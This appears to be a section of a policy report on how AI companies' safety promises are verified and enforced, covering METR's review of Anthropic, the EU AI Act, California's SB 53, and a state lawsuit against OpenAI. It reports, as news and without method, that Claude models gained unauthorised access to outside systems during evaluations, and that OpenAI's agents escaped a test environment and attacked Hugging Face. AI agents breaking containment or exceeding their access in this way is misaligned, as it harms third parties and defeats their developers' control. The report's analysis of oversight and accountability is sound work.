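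METR published the first results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

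Deeper access gave METR better evidence without giving the public much more to check. In October, METR had seen relatively little, and Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's review. METR had seen much more by November, but readers had to take more on trust. Even then, METR couldn't settle every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

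The access did let METR question whether Anthropic had reached one of its own thresholds. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, which is well short of finding that Anthropic had broken a promise. An outsider working from public documents would have had almost no basis for raising this possibility.

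### Finding incidents afterwards

When a model causes harm, the victim may notice, and the developer usually has a transcript of what the model did, though the right transcript can be hard to find. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

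In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the earlier search had left out, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

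METR's involvement helped expose the fourth incident before METR's staff had examined anything, because Anthropic had to assemble the records for someone else. The larger search is fairly good evidence that those transcripts contain no other serious incident of this kind. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because the first scan looked only for signs of internet access and the second relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude models.

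## Do the conditions that made state agreements work exist for AI companies?

An outsider who catches an AI company breaking a promise can publish the evidence, but the company may suffer very little as a result. Where state agreements changed behaviour, someone could often impose economic losses for a breach. The United States threatened countries that fished with driftnets with import bans, and foreign banks grew wary of customers from countries on FATF's public lists.

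Unlike states, AI companies are subject to laws that governments pass. By December 2026, laws in Europe and California had turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties, though neither had led to a known fine. Customers and investors have done much less to hold the companies to their promises, and antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to hold one another to them.

### The European code

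The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, including foreign ones. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they meet these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

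A signatory that ignores the Code hasn't automatically broken the law, but it may struggle to prove that it obeyed the Act. Companies therefore have a reason to sign the Code that they didn't have with the Seoul commitments. Mistral signed the European Code, although by June 2026 it had published no safety framework for Seoul. Its signature doesn't show that it follows the Code.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's obligations for providers on 2 August 2026. According to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can demand information and access to a model, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to start with technical discussions. Its AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team.

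Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty companies received one, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, connects the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic to incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The two companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, which the Office judged insufficient. Unlike a researcher who makes the same complaint, the Office can fine a company that ignores it.

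Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models. But the Act does require a company to report when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, companies' promises about internal testing have uncertain legal backing in Europe.

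### California makes companies follow their own rules

California's law goes further towards making a company's own promise enforceable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times as many as the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

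SB 53 also closes a gap that Google used with Gemini 2.5 Pro, by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. The law protects safety employees who report violations, and it bans companies from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

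A company still writes the rules it has to follow, and can rewrite them. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. So it could legally loosen a threshold shortly before a model crossed it.

SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A hypothetical company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in that much in about 18 minutes. Under the EU's 3 percent limit, the same company could owe $900 million. In the inequality g ≤ q × L, SB 53 does more to raise q, the chance of detection, than L, the loss that follows. The legal loss would be larger if a court counted many separate violations, and bad publicity could add to the total loss.

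Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026) and called the relevant wording in its framework ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating (Fortune, 2026).

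The watchdog's September allegation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a framework that promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such ratings in the reports on three later releases. OpenAI again said it complied. It had assessed those models under an older framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't assess loss of control. A reader can confirm that the ratings are missing, but only a court can decide whether the older assessments satisfy the law.

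California's SB 53 did not cover the biggest incident of its first year. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories before passing the bill, so a company could have a serious near miss without having to report it.

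### When a promise may have misled people

Consumer law can also punish a company that breaks a public promise if its statements misled people, though it generally doesn't require companies to keep every promise. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, then failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's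 spokesperson said the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the two counts use the same definition, the public knew about only a third of the incidents. The attorney general says that even with subpoenas, the state mostly received public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

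The case is untested, and the size of any penalty is hard to predict. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, each would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order on testing could matter more than the money.

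Even if California wins, companies may respond by promising less, because a company that never says its tests are secure can't mislead anyone about their security. SB 53 limits this response by requiring a framework, but companies can still qualify the commitments in it with phrases like "where appropriate".

Other states' suits are less relevant to safety frameworks because they are about harm to people who use ChatGPT. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive-practices law, and at least seven other states have also sued.

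A government can also negotiate promises with one company and make them binding. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this in 2025 as a condition of letting OpenAI restructure, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report. The agreement's requirements included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The state had leverage because OpenAI needed its approval, and it won't have the same leverage over most companies.

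| Law | Does a company's own promise become enforceable? | Maximum penalty | Known enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Indirectly: following the voluntary Code helps to show compliance | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | Formal requests for information |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but the company can change its framework | $1 million per violation | None; OpenAI disputes a watchdog's allegations |
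| California's unfair-competition law | Only if it misled people or the company's conduct was otherwise unfair or unlawful | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders and repayment | One suit over safety testing, undecided |

### Customers, insurers and investors

There is no well-documented case of a customer, insurer, investor or government buyer penalising an AI company for breaking a safety pledge. The Hugging Face attack was an obvious opportunity to do so, but OpenAI said it hadn't affected its own customers' data or service, so those customers had little reason to leave. According to Huxiu, Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly seek to hold it responsible.

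Companies that buy AI services rarely face fines like those that made banks heed FATF's lists. Suppose an insurance firm would lose $3 million by switching from the best model to a safer developer's second-best one. If the danger falls on strangers, the firm saves nothing by switching, so it stays. It would probably switch if its regulator threatened a $5 million fine for using a developer that had failed an audit. A regulator could apply such a rule fairly only if auditors used a common method and published their results.

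Insurers have a stronger motive than most customers, because they would have to pay for some of the damage. But to charge careful developers less, they would need to see test records that developers seldom share. They would also need a history of claims, and there is hardly any. Soares describes the July attack as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

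Investors can sue a company that deceives them about something important to the value of their shares. Such lawsuits matter more as AI developers start to sell shares to the public. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of harm from errors or misalignment in autonomous systems. These warnings inform investors but also protect the company, because a shareholder who has read them will find it harder to claim deception. Investors may also profit when a company releases a model sooner by breaking a promise.

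Governments are large customers and could write a company's safety framework into a contract, so that breaking the promise would also breach the contract. Federal agencies could also use contracts to weaken the rules, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

### Can rivals make restraint conditional?

States often keep promises because others will stop cooperating if they don't. AI companies have proposed a similar arrangement by endorsing a pause on the condition that all the leading developers observe it. For this to work, each company has to find out quickly when another cheats.

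Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented companies with different danger thresholds, agree to stop training for six months. Alder secretly keeps training, and Birch finds out only when Alder releases a new model 150 days later. Alder could then be up to five months ahead. If inspectors had compared the two companies' electricity use every 30 days, its lead would have been closer to one month. Faster detection therefore reduces g, the gain from cheating, as well as raising q.

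Retaliation is also more dangerous between AI companies than in trade. A state can answer a broken tariff deal by raising its own tariffs, which is costly but familiar. If Alder breaks the agreement, Birch's obvious response is to resume training, which the agreement was supposed to prevent. Suppliers of chips or cloud computing could cut Alder off instead, but doing so jointly could raise antitrust problems.

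A company can generally decide on its own to slow down, but competitors who agree to limit what they make or sell may break US antitrust law, even if they mean well. On 18 September 2026, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press, which reported the suit, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

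Both could be right, because they may be about different kinds of work. Companies can probably share a method for testing models without agreeing to sell less. A mutual pause is much harder to defend, since it restricts output by design. The suit may fail, and public statements alone don't prove an agreement, but the suit still gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A pledge with a date, a limit and a condition about rivals is the easiest to check, but it looks the most like an agreement between competitors.

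A waiver could reduce this risk, but the companies might use it to protect their profits as well as the public. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every developer to meet the same limit would avoid much of the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

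### Where the comparison with states breaks down

FATF's standards cover more than 200 economies, whereas only six companies signed the September accord at the White House. A small group is easier to inspect, but each absence matters more, because a pause that leaves out one leading developer may put that developer ahead. The voluntary pacts have all left out important developers. The Seoul list included one Chinese company, Zhipu, and the Paris Call and the September accord included none.

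Laws can reach some of these outsiders. The EU sent information requests to companies from several regions, because its authority depends on where a company offers its models. A Chinese developer that wants European customers therefore has to obey the AI Act even if it signs nothing. Like the American threat to close its fish market, this pressure relies on the need for market access, so it gives little leverage over a company that can do without European customers.

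AI products change far faster than international reviewers can assess them. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. FATF members discuss a country's report at least 27 weeks after the assessors' visit. On that timetable, a review of the June model would have been ready around the end of the year, after two newer releases. Inspectors could instead examine the company's procedures, which change more slowly, but a sound procedure doesn't prove that a particular model is safe.

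Companies have trade secrets, much as states have military secrets. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025 to block a separate California law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

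But a company can't refuse an inspector on grounds of sovereignty, as Russia did with the investigator of abuses in Chechnya. A legislature can require a company to open its records. Singapore's 2014 haze law similarly targeted companies that the country couldn't reach through the treaty. Secrecy is therefore a much weaker reason to give up on verifying companies' commitments than states' commitments. Regulators can examine confidential evidence and publish only a verdict, if a government gives them the power and staff to do so.

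### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they let companies try out rules before legislators make them compulsory. The best evidence for this is California's SB 53, which took its form from companies' voluntary safety frameworks. The Legislature's findings say that the major developers had already established such frameworks, but that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and that mandatory reporting was needed. Anthropic, which already had a framework, supported the bill.

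The North Sea states had similarly put some of their declarations into treaties. But California's law also kept a weakness of the pledges by letting each company set its own limits. Without the companies' frameworks to start from, the legislature might have set a common limit or passed nothing.

Critics argue that pledges give politicians an excuse to wait, while companies lobby against anything stronger. California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' assessments of internally used models out of public view. This shows that companies that make pledges may still face weak laws, but not that the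 pledges made the laws weak.

In Washington, it is also unclear whether voluntary commitments delay legislation. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked and President Trump opposes federal legislation. The accord lets the administration say it has acted, which may reduce pressure for a law. But Trump's opposition and the deadlock both came before the accord, so Congress might well have passed nothing anyway. The companies promised in 2023 to keep their commitments until regulation replaced them, and more than three years later no federal law had done so.

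Incidents may matter more than pledges. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The best-supported conclusion is that pledges have shaped what at least one law requires, but nobody has shown that they sped up or delayed legislation.

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, with enough access for qualified outside experts to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when models crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government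 publishes frontier AI control call*).

The call for compulsory testing is itself non-binding, so it doesn't require any company to test anything. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were among its supporters. Seven weeks later, the same four governments endorsed the Paris Call, in which companies agreed to outside evaluation only "where appropriate". They had asked for compulsory testing when only governments were signing, but accepted much weaker wording once companies had to sign too. They may see the voluntary text as a step towards compulsory testing.
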